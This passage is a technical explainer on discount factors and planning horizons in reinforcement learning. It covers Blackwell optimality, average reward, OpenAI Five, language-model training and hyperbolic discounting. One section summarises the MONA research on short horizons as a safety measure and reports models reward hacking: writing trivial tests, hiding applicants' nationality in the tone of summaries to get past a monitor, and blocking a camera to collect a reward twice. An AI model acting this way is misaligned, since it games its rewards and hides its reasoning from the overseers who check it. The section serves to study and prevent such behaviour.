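At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. At 0.99, the information-gathering agent is clearly ahead because it tests more often, about ten times per episode instead of six in Diagnosis and five instead of two in Bandit. On a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. One passage in the paper describes performance as robust across these discount factors, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 86% to 60% in Bandit.

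The loss from waiting seems to explain the change better than the length of the horizon does. Cooper and Velasquez say that heavy discounting makes the horizon shorter than the number of observations the agent needs, but γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, and the agent needs only five or ten observations. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step loses 0.5 at γ = 0.95, but only 0.1 at γ = 0.99. A yes-or-no test that is right 80% of the time can add a bonus of at most about 0.19. This is smaller than the loss from waiting at 0.95 and larger than the loss at 0.99, where the behaviour changes.

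More testing did not always bring much more reward. At γ = 0.99, the information-gathering agent averaged −1.56 in Diagnosis, against −1.65 for the planner, because the extra tests offset nearly all the reward from the extra correct answers. In Bandit its lead was larger, 6.23 against 5.53.

### The discount factor above which the best policy stops changing

In the fork, the best choice stops changing once γ passes 0.724. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a point below 1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, and solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different functions of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of γ. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so their values cross at finitely many points, and the ranking of policies in each state stays fixed between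 the last of these points and γ = 1.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* restates David Blackwell's theorem that finite problems always have such a policy. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with showing that the whole range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy.

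Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every best policy is also Blackwell optimal. This is slightly stricter than requiring one Blackwell-optimal policy to remain best at all higher values. In their example, action A gives a reward of 1 now. Action B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so it beats A only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Action C gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, so it never beats A but ties with it at γ = 0.75. A is a best choice at every γ from 0.5 upwards, but an algorithm running at 0.75 may return C, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75.

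A designer with no reason to discount could in principle avoid this problem by setting γ above the break-even value, but that value can be extremely close to 1. If an action brings a reward of 100 now and a penalty of 101 after 1,000 steps, the break-even formula gives γ* ≈ 0.99999, a horizon of about 100,500 steps.

Rare events can make the required horizon much longer. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) construct problems from a chain of states in which each link has probability 1/M. With n states and whole-number rewards between −1 and 1, the horizon at the Blackwell discount factor is more than Mⁿ⁻¹ steps. With eleven states and probabilities of one in ten, that is more than ten billion steps, or 317 years at one step per second.

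Allamigeon and colleagues also give a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough. For any problem with eleven states, probabilities that are multiples of one tenth and the same rewards, a horizon of about 37 trillion steps suffices. The general bound from Grand-Clément and Petrik is much looser and would require a γ with more than 600 nines after the decimal point for the same problem. Even without randomness, some problems have thresholds whose horizons grow faster than any power of the number of states.

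These are worst cases, and many problems resemble the fork, where a modest γ is enough, but a learning agent can't tell which kind of problem it has. Naik and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know beforehand, and that most learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that when the rules are fully known, linear programming can solve a problem at the guaranteed γ in polynomial time. However, the number of Bellman sweeps grows with the horizon.

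### Average reward, the main rival

An agent in an endless task can do without γ by maximising its average reward per step:

average reward = limit, as T grows, of (R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T)/(T + 1)

In the repeated service decision, paying for every service avoids all later repairs and gives an average reward of −100 per step, while skipping every service gives −1,000. An average-reward agent therefore pays, but the discounted agent with γ = 0.95 does not.

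Wait time no longer matters under average reward, and Naik and colleagues consider that right for continuing tasks such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre. Their main argument, though, is that discounting may leave no policy that counts as best. Under the usual definition, the best policy must have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state, but a large system has to use a neural network, which cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, each may be better than another in some states and worse in others, so that none is best. Under mild conditions, average reward gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared.

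One could also get a single number by averaging the discounted values over all states. If each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it, γ drops out. Starting from a state drawn in those proportions, the expected reward is the same at every later step, namely the average reward, so the expected return is

average reward × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = average reward / (1−γ)

The policy with the highest average reward ranks first whatever γ is, but ordinary discounted algorithms do not necessarily maximise average reward. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which is why the agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later switches its choice when γ crosses 0.87.

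The alternative is to count only the states in which the agent starts. Naik and colleagues reject this because a long-lived agent may never return to those states. Their reason is reasonable for a data centre, but less so where the early period matters in its own right. An agent managing a patient's treatment, for example, should give a lot of weight to what happens to the patient from today.

Average reward is also weakest here, because early losses disappear in the long-run average just as early gains do. Suppose a drastic plan loses one million per step for 1,000 steps and then earns 1 per step forever, while a steady plan earns 0.999 per step from the start. An agent maximizing average reward chooses the drastic plan because its average is higher. After the losses end, that plan earns only 0.001 more per step than the steady plan, so it needs about a trillion steps to make up the initial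 loss of one billion, or nearly 32,000 years at one step per second. A discounted agent would choose the drastic plan only if γ were above roughly 1 − 10⁻¹².

Blackwell optimality can distinguish between plans that have the same average reward. When γ is close to 1, a policy's value is approximately its average reward divided by 1−γ, plus a fixed amount that reflects early gains and losses. Blackwell optimality therefore ranks policies by average reward first and uses early rewards only to break ties. This is why *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* describes Blackwell-optimal policies as also reducing temporary costs to some degree. But the drastic plan's average is higher by 0.001, so it is also the Blackwell-optimal choice.

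Average reward does not help with a one-off decision. Both branches of the fork end after a few steps, so each has an average reward of zero over an endless future.

It also does not always get the robot to its goal. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to its starting point every time it arrives, with a bonus for each arrival. In the row of six cells, a round trip costs 15 minus the bonus and takes six steps, including the return. Staying in cell 0 costs 1 per step, so the robot makes the trip only if the bonus is above 9. In larger problems, too big a bonus makes the robot choose a short, higher-cost route over a longer, lower-cost one, because the short route lets it collect the bonus more often. The designer therefore has to choose the bonus instead of γ.

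Many average-reward algorithms also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes by eventually returning from any state it might enter to the states that matter in the long run. An explosion that destroys the plant violates that assumption. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that some of the conditions these algorithms need are computationally hard to verify even with a complete model of the problem.

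## Which horizons trained agents are given, and why

Designers often train an agent with a lower discount factor than the task calls for, partly because this makes training faster and more stable. A lower discount factor can also help when the agent has limited data about its environment. A plan that looks far ahead using wrong information can do worse than a shorter plan, even when both are judged on long-run results.

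The designer judges the finished policy using the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, while the agent learns or plans using the guidance discount factor, written γ below. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark set of Atari games. Researchers score agents there with γ_eval = 1 but typically train them with a smaller γ.

### Short sight against wrong predictions

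Jiang and colleagues proved the main result on this trade-off in 2015, and Khetarpal and colleagues restate it. In their setup, an agent tries every action in every state m times and uses these samples to estimate how likely each next state is. It then calculates the best policy for this estimated model, using the guidance factor γ. The planning loss is the difference in return between the best possible policy and this one in the real environment, with both returns discounted by γ_eval.

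If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability

planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + 2γu / (1−γ)²

where u = √( ln(40K) / 2m ) measures how inaccurate the estimated model may be. K is the number of states, times the number of actions, times the number of policies that could be best at γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The formula is easier to read in terms of horizons. Let H = 1/(1−γ) be the agent's effective horizon and H_eval the horizon at γ_eval. The bound then becomes

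planning loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2γH²u

The term in brackets is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The other term is the loss from the inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong probability at one step affects the predicted value of about H later steps, and the plan can contain such an error at each of its H steps. At γ = 0 this term is zero, since an agent that ignores the next state loses nothing by predicting it wrongly.

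The table applies the bound to a problem with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. It uses all 1,024 possible policies at every γ, which slightly overstates the model error at low γ.

| γ | Loss from short sight | Loss from model error, 10,000 samples | Total | Loss from model error, 1,000,000 samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.01 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.7 | 94.7 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
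| 0.95 | 80 | 19.8 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 517 | 517 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

With 10,000 samples of each action in each state, the total is lowest near γ = 0.9. With a million, it is lowest close to 0.99. For a fixed K, the total is lowest at a horizon of H = ½ + 1/(4u). Because u is inversely proportional to the square root of m, the number of samples, doubling the horizon takes about four times as much data.

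These totals are nearly worthless as guarantees. No policy in this problem can lose more than 100, so a limit of 94.7 excludes very little and one of 517 excludes nothing. With only five samples, the formula would give γ = 0 as the best choice. Khetarpal and colleagues found by experiment that an intermediate γ works best in small random problems of this size, and that the best γ rises with the number of samples. The bound therefore gets the direction of this trend right but overstates the risk of planning further ahead.

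### Borrowing data from related tasks

An agent that faces a series of similar tasks can use a longer horizon in later tasks by drawing on what it learned in earlier ones. Khetarpal and colleagues studied tasks with the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different transition probabilities. For each new task, their agent estimates these probabilities from a few samples and mixes that estimate with the average estimate from all earlier tasks. The more alike the tasks are, the more weight it gives to the average.

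If the tasks are identical, m samples from each of T tasks are as good as mT samples from one task, so the model error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mT). If the tasks differ, pooling their samples adds another error, because the average doesn't exactly describe any single task.

In the experiments, the agent faced 15 closely related tasks and sampled each action in each state five times per task. With γ_eval = 0.99, the guidance factor with the smallest loss was below 0.5 after a few tasks and above 0.7 after more. The best planning horizon therefore grew from under two steps to more than three, still far short of the 100-step evaluation horizon. When the tasks had little in common, the best guidance factor stayed around 0.5.

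An agent cannot know its best γ in advance, so Khetarpal and colleagues tried two schedules for raising it. One adapts a rule from Dong and others, in which the horizon is the fifth root of the amount of data, so doubling the horizon requires 32 times as much data. The other follows the shape of the bound that Khetarpal and colleagues derived, plus an offset that the designer must choose. Agents using either schedule had smaller losses than one that kept γ at 0.99. The researchers chose offsets of 0.25 to 0.5 by looking at where losses were smallest in the same kind of problem, so the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the second schedule.

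### A higher γ in deep reinforcement learning

The proof covers agents that plan with an explicit model. Many deep-learning agents have no such model and learn action values or a policy directly, so we need experiments to find out whether a longer horizon helps them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a useful experiment, because the agents can be compared with a good policy known from theory.

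The agent controls a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. The algorithm's only feedback is how many bits of each guess are right. At every step, the agent decides how many new guesses the algorithm should generate. Its reward increases with progress and decreases with the number of guesses.

A policy derived from theory takes about 67 steps to find the string when n = 50 and about 150 when n = 100. The usual γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is long enough for the smaller problem but not the larger one. More than 64% of the steps also come late in the search, where the choice of how many guesses to generate matters most. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suspected that discounting was why their agents did well on small problems and badly on large ones.

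The experiments tested five values of γ on a double deep Q-network, a variant of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimates of action values. The table gives the expected running time of the best policy found, divided by n, so lower is better.

| γ | Effective horizon | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 8.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 7.20 |
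| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 6.13 |
| 1 | no discounting | 4.93 | 5.50 | 6.03 |
| Policy from theory | – | 5.45 | 5.83 | 6.28 |
| Optimal policy | – | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.75 |

The two highest values of γ beat the policy from theory at every size, while γ = 0.99 beat it only at n = 50, and by a small margin. Raising γ from 0.9998 to 1 helped very little, as expected when the horizon is already far longer than the episode.

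Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a larger γ covers more of the episode but makes learning less stable. Their evidence for the instability comes mainly from experiments with a modified reward. To encourage exploration, they subtracted a constant from the reward at every step, which makes untried actions look better than familiar ones. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is small when an agent finds a good policy early and keeps it. At n = 100 with the modified reward, this area rose from 0.34 at γ = 0.99 to 4.26 at γ = 1. With the plain reward, it fell from 4.32 to 0.99 over the same change in γ, though learning still fluctuated.

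The likely cause is the size of the numbers the network has to learn. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the value of an endless run by 3/(1−γ), which is 300 at γ = 0.99 and 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the training updates were also very large at γ = 0.99, where the modified reward worked best, and at γ = 1 they levelled off instead of growing without limit.

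Raising γ did not consistently help the other algorithm in the study, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly from sampled returns. With the plain reward, PPO never beat the policy from theory at n = 100 or above, at any γ. Without discounting, returns vary much more between runs, and this noise directly affects PPO's updates, whereas a Q-network averages much of it away in its value estimates. An automatic search over seven PPO settings, including γ, gave γ = 0.986. The resulting agents learned more steadily but still did not beat the policy from theory on the larger problems.

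### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 in an early training run of OpenAI Five, its program for *Dota 2*, a game that lasts about 40 minutes on average. The company gives the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes, which correspond to effective horizons of about 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes. By comparison, the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. OpenAI Five's final horizon was 14 minutes.

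The program that beat the world champions in April 2019 went further. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over ten months, which corresponds to raising γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. A victory 40 minutes away has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the lower γ and 0.06 at the higher one. At the lower γ, the program could therefore learn only from nearer rewards, such as those for kills.

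To test the effect of the horizon on its own, the researchers also took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They started from a skilled agent because they expected only agents that already play well to plan far ahead. That fits the lesson from small problems that the horizon should grow with what the agent knows, although OpenAI Five did not plan with an explicit model.

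The last extension may not have been necessary. The team later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and this agent won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had the advantage of training in the finished environment from the start, but its record shows that a 14-minute horizon was not essential to reach that level.

OpenAI Five's horizon was also far longer than the stretch of play used to calculate each update, which *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* gives as 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. As in the corridor example, the value estimates gradually carried the effect of later rewards back to earlier decisions.

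### Language models: the episode as the horizon

Language models also learn by reinforcement, usually after first training on text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. When the model stops or reaches its token limit, a program called a verifier checks the final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

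When a language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its expected return with γ = 1 is the probability of a correct answer, which is what designers want to maximise. A γ that suits a robot would be too low here. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the reward's weight at the first token is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with γ = 0.99 and about 0.37 with γ = 0.9999.

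This explains why γ = 1 is the natural choice for tasks of this type, though it doesn't establish which value any particular company uses. Without discounting, all rewards within the episode have full weight and nothing after it counts, so the designer sets the horizon by choosing when the episode ends and what the grader checks. Suppose a coding model earns its reward when a program passes a set of tests. A fault that crashes the program a month later doesn't reduce the model's reward, because the episode is over. Neither does a fault that appears during the episode but that the tests don't cover.

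Ayoub and colleagues put γ back, slightly below 1, to make models reason more briefly. Long reasoning costs computing time, and an undiscounted model has no reason to avoid it. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of tokens in the correct answers. When γ is very close to 1,

return ≈ p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

The model gains most from accuracy, and when two ways of answering are equally accurate, it gains more from the shorter one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a policy that stays best as γ approaches 1 has the highest accuracy available and, among policies that accurate, gives the shortest correct answers. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

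How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a model can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 70% of the time. The break-even formula gives γ* = (0.7/0.8)^(1/800) ≈ 0.99983, a horizon of about 6,000 tokens. Even at γ = 0.999, the model earns more discounted reward by giving the short, less accurate answer. A single γ for a set of problems must be high enough for the most demanding one.

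In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only the reasoning tokens as delay, so the model had no incentive to cut the formatting or presentation of its answer. Because discounting produces shorter answers, they sampled more answers per question to keep the total amount of training text comparable. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, among others, the discounted models gave substantially shorter answers and matched the accuracy of the undiscounted ones. However, accuracy starts to fall when the reasoning is shortened below a length that varies with the problem.

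The γ used in training is different from the time preference that a language model expresses in its answers. A researcher can ask a model to choose between 100 dollars today and various larger sums in a year, and find the sum at which its choice switches. If it switches at 120 dollars, its answers imply a discount rate of 20% a year. But a model trained with γ = 1 could give this answer, because it has learned from what people write about money. As with people, the rate may also reflect inflation or the risk of not being paid.

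A planning horizon is also different from the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It describes what a model can do, whereas γ and the episode length describe what training rewarded. A model trained on hour-long episodes with γ = 1 can still fail at most ten-minute tasks, and a model with short-sighted training may still be able to do longer tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

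### A short horizon as a safety measure

Farquhar and colleagues propose giving agents a short horizon to guard against plans that people cannot check. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In some reward hacks, an early action earns little by itself but makes a later, undeserved reward possible. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no incentive to learn that early action.

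Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains the agent with γ = 0, a horizon of one step. To keep the agent useful, an overseer also rewards each action according to how much it seems likely to help later. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer foresees those benefits. A step can be a complete response of many tokens, so γ = 0 does not mean the model looks only one token ahead.

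In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for passing the tests, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in the horizon. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters had initially instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

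Another model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it used this difference to decide. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

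The experiment is stronger evidence that a longer horizon produces hidden coordination between steps than that monitoring does. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, which could have taught the ordinary model to evade it. But the results were much the same in one run where the experimenters accidentally rewarded such mentions instead. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

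The third experiment varied the horizon directly. On a small grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box fall. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. It did not learn this trick with a horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. When the experimenters added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn the trick.

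The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried an overseer that let a fixed copy of the loan model finish each episode and used the outcome as its approval. The hidden signals came back, because the copy responded to the tone of the summaries. The overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing what it leads to. That judgement can be slow and expensive, and can even involve a prediction market or a research project, because it doesn't have to be made while the agent is acting.

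This restriction also makes an agent less likely to learn good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of such strategies in order to exclude bad ones.

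A short horizon also removes the agent's own reason to prevent delayed harm. In the earlier choice between servicing a machine for 100 and letting it break down, an agent with γ = 0 skips the service unless the overseer's approval of it is worth more than 100. If the overseer does not foresee the breakdown, nothing in training will make the agent foresee it either.

A short horizon doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, either. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Designers can shorten the steps until they can judge each one accurately, but shorter steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

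Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025. They thought those systems could not do enough harm to justify the loss of performance, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Their case for a short horizon is strongest for agents that can cause serious harm through plans their overseers do not understand.

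## Hyperbolic discounting and plans that reverse

With a constant γ, each step of delay removes the same share of a reward's weight, whether it is the next step or the thousandth. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first steps remove a large share and later steps remove less and less. A reward after a delay of t has the weight

1/(1 + kt)

Here k is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls at first, whereas in earlier formulas it counted steps. The weight falls to one half at a delay of 1/k. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the discount rate at delay t as k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero.

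The table compares the two curves when both remove about 1% for the first step.

| Delay in steps | Exponential weight, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0099 |

Over ten steps, the difference is negligible. At 1,000 steps, the hyperbolic weight is about 2,100 times the exponential one.

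Interest in this curve comes from experiments on how people and animals choose. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, William Fedus and colleagues cite evidence of hyperbolic discounting in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a typical finding. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow.

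Such reversals are good evidence against a constant discount rate, but weaker evidence that the discount curve is a hyperbola. Fedus and colleagues note that people's discount rates also depend on the size of the reward, so someone who reverses a choice between $1 million and $1.1 million might not reverse one between $1 and $1.10. They also cite the review by Frederick and colleagues as part of a debate over whether the hyperbola describes people accurately.

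### How a preference reverses

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per month and must choose between 100 in one month and 150 in three months. The first is worth 100/2 = 50 now and the second is worth 150/4 = 37.5, so the agent prefers the 100.

A year earlier, the same payments were 13 and 15 months away. The 100 was then worth 100/14 ≈ 7.1 and the 150 was worth 150/16 ≈ 9.4, so the agent planned to wait for the 150. Its preference reverses when the earlier payment is three months away and both are worth 25, although neither the payments nor the agent's information about them has changed.

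A constant γ cannot produce this reversal. If the earlier payment is s months away, the agent compares 100γˢ with 150γˢ⁺². Dividing both by γˢ leaves 100 and 150γ², so s has no effect on the choice. An agent with γ above 0.816 per month waits for the 150 however far away the payments are, and an agent with a lower γ always takes the 100. *Being serious about non-commitment* gives this as the fundamental reason constant discounting is time-consistent, meaning that the plan the agent judges best today is still the one it judges best when the later steps come due.

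Economists often use a simpler form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps later has the weight

βγᵗ, with β between 0 and 1

The factor β represents a bias towards the present, while γ represents patience between later dates. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 per month, the agent prefers the 150 as long as both payments lie ahead, because β reduces both by the same factor. When the 100 becomes available immediately, the 150 is two months away and worth only 150 × 0.6 × 0.99² ≈ 88, so the agent takes the 100. A quasi-hyperbolic agent therefore switches only when the 100 is available immediately, whereas the hyperbolic agent switches three months earlier.

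### Which weights keep a plan consistent

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that a constant γ is the only time-consistent way to discount if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Let d(t) be the weight at delay t, with d(0) = 1. After one step, a reward that was t + 1 steps away is t steps away, so its weight changes from d(t + 1) to d(t). Comparisons between rewards all stay the same only if every weight grows by the same factor. So d(t + 1) = γd(t) for some fixed γ, which gives d(t) = γᵗ.

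Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at each age are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. If the ratio between two weights changed, one could choose a reward for each date so that the agent valued the two equally at first but later preferred one. Slightly increasing the other reward would then make the agent prefer that reward at first and reverse its preference later.

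This allows many consistent alternatives to a constant γ, provided that each weight depends on the reward's date, not on the delay before it. For example, an agent can give equal weight to every reward up to step 1,000 and none to later rewards. Its horizon shrinks as step 1,000 approaches, but its plans do not change.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is different, because its cut-off moves forward with it. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, such an agent can stop once, and the reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent gives equal weight to the current reward and the next one and ignores the rest, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never stops and earns nothing. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards for stopping at the first four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it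 plans to stop at the third step and does so.

In practice, few planners fail this badly. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seems to cause serious inconsistency only rarely, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that small changes in the weights from one step to the next cause only a small loss by the agent's original standards. Rounding errors in γ and a distant enough cut-off therefore do little harm.

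Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced a similar failure with hyperbolic weights. At every step, their simulated agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. At one value of the hyperbolic parameter, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then start the route. It never started, and earned 792 over 200 steps instead of a possible 33,000. With a constant γ, the researchers detected no departures from plan at any of the ten values they tried.

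The reported parameter values are hard to trust, because agents became more far-sighted as the parameter rose, while the printed formula implies the opposite. The agents' endless postponement still clearly illustrates the harm inconsistency can do.

An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for the reversal. In the example with two payments, the hyperbolic agent values the 150 at about 2.2 more than the 100 a year ahead, so it should be willing to pay up to 2.2 then to commit to waiting. If it cannot commit, it can treat its later decisions as those of other players in a game and choose its best response to them.

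Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has a stable solution, one that no single decision-maker gains by departing from. But it can have several. In the stopping problem, the agent that looks two steps ahead can stop at every odd step or at every even step, because it should wait if it expects to stop at the next step and stop now if it expects to wait. The two solutions give it rewards of 2/3 and 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as another reason to choose time-consistent weights.

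### Hyperbolic weights from an uncertain hazard

Hyperbolic discounting can come from a sensible calculation about risk, even though the reversals it causes make it look like a defect. A constant γ corresponds to a known, constant hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent that does not know the hazard rate.

Suppose a machine is equally likely to have a 10% or a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is the average of 0.9¹⁰⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. A machine known to have a 5.05% chance of failing at each step, the average of the two, has only a 0.56% chance of lasting that long. The average chance of survival falls quickly at first, as the riskier machines fail, and then slowly, because nearly all the machines that survive 100 steps are the safer type.

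To get exactly the hyperbola, let the hazard rate λ be constant but unknown. If λ were known, the chance of surviving to time t would be e^(−λt), which corresponds to γ = e^(−λ). Suppose the agent's prior belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones:

p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k)

Averaging the survival chance over this belief gives

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

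So k is the average hazard that the agent expects, and a reward's hyperbolic weight is its chance of arriving. Other beliefs about the hazard give other curves. For example, if every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

*Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) restates a 1928 theorem that identifies which curves can come from such an average. These curves are continuous, and smooth after time zero, with successive derivatives that alternate in sign. A weight that drops abruptly to zero after a fixed delay is not continuous, so no belief about a constant hazard can justify it.

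In discrete time, quasi-hyperbolic weights can also describe an agent that assigns probability 1 − β to receiving no rewards after the present one, and otherwise expects a constant hazard at each step.

Disagreement about discount rates can have the same effect as uncertainty. According to *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015), a society whose members each discount at a different constant rate may have a collective rate that varies over time. Similar averaging of different rates is one argument for government discount rates that decline over time.

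Fedus and colleagues give two conditions under which hyperbolic weights should help an agent. The hazard must be unknown, for example because each episode has its own hidden hazard, and the agent must face a trade-off between smaller early rewards and larger late ones. If either condition is missing, a constant γ does just as well.

### What survival teaches the agent

If an agent has survived for a long time, the hazard is probably low. An agent that uses hyperbolic weights because it doubts the hazard should take this into account. After surviving for a time s, Bayes' rule turns its belief about λ into another exponential distribution, with a lower mean:

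k′ = k/(1 + ks)

In the example with two payments, k = 1 per month. An agent that survives the first 12 months should then use k′ = 1/13. The 100 in one month is now worth 100 × 13/14 ≈ 93, and the 150 in three months is worth 150 × 13/16 ≈ 122. The agent still prefers the 150, as it did a year earlier.

The same holds for any pair of payments. With the updated k′, the weight of a reward after a further delay t is

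1/(1 + k′t) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t))

This is the original weight for that date, multiplied by 1 + ks. The multiplier is the same for all dates, so the weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition and the agent never reverses a plan.

The inconsistency therefore arises when an agent returns to its original k at every step, as if it had learned nothing from surviving. Returning to the original k would not be justified even if the hazard changed at random from step to step. If each step's hazard were drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, the average chance of surviving any step would be 1/(1 + k), and the correct discounting would be exponential with γ = 1/(1 + k).

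So an uncertain hazard explains why someone might give hyperbolic weights to a set of delays on a single day, but not by itself why they would abandon a plan a month later. Fedus and colleagues credit Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) with showing that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce such reversals.

### Learning hyperbolic values from many discount factors

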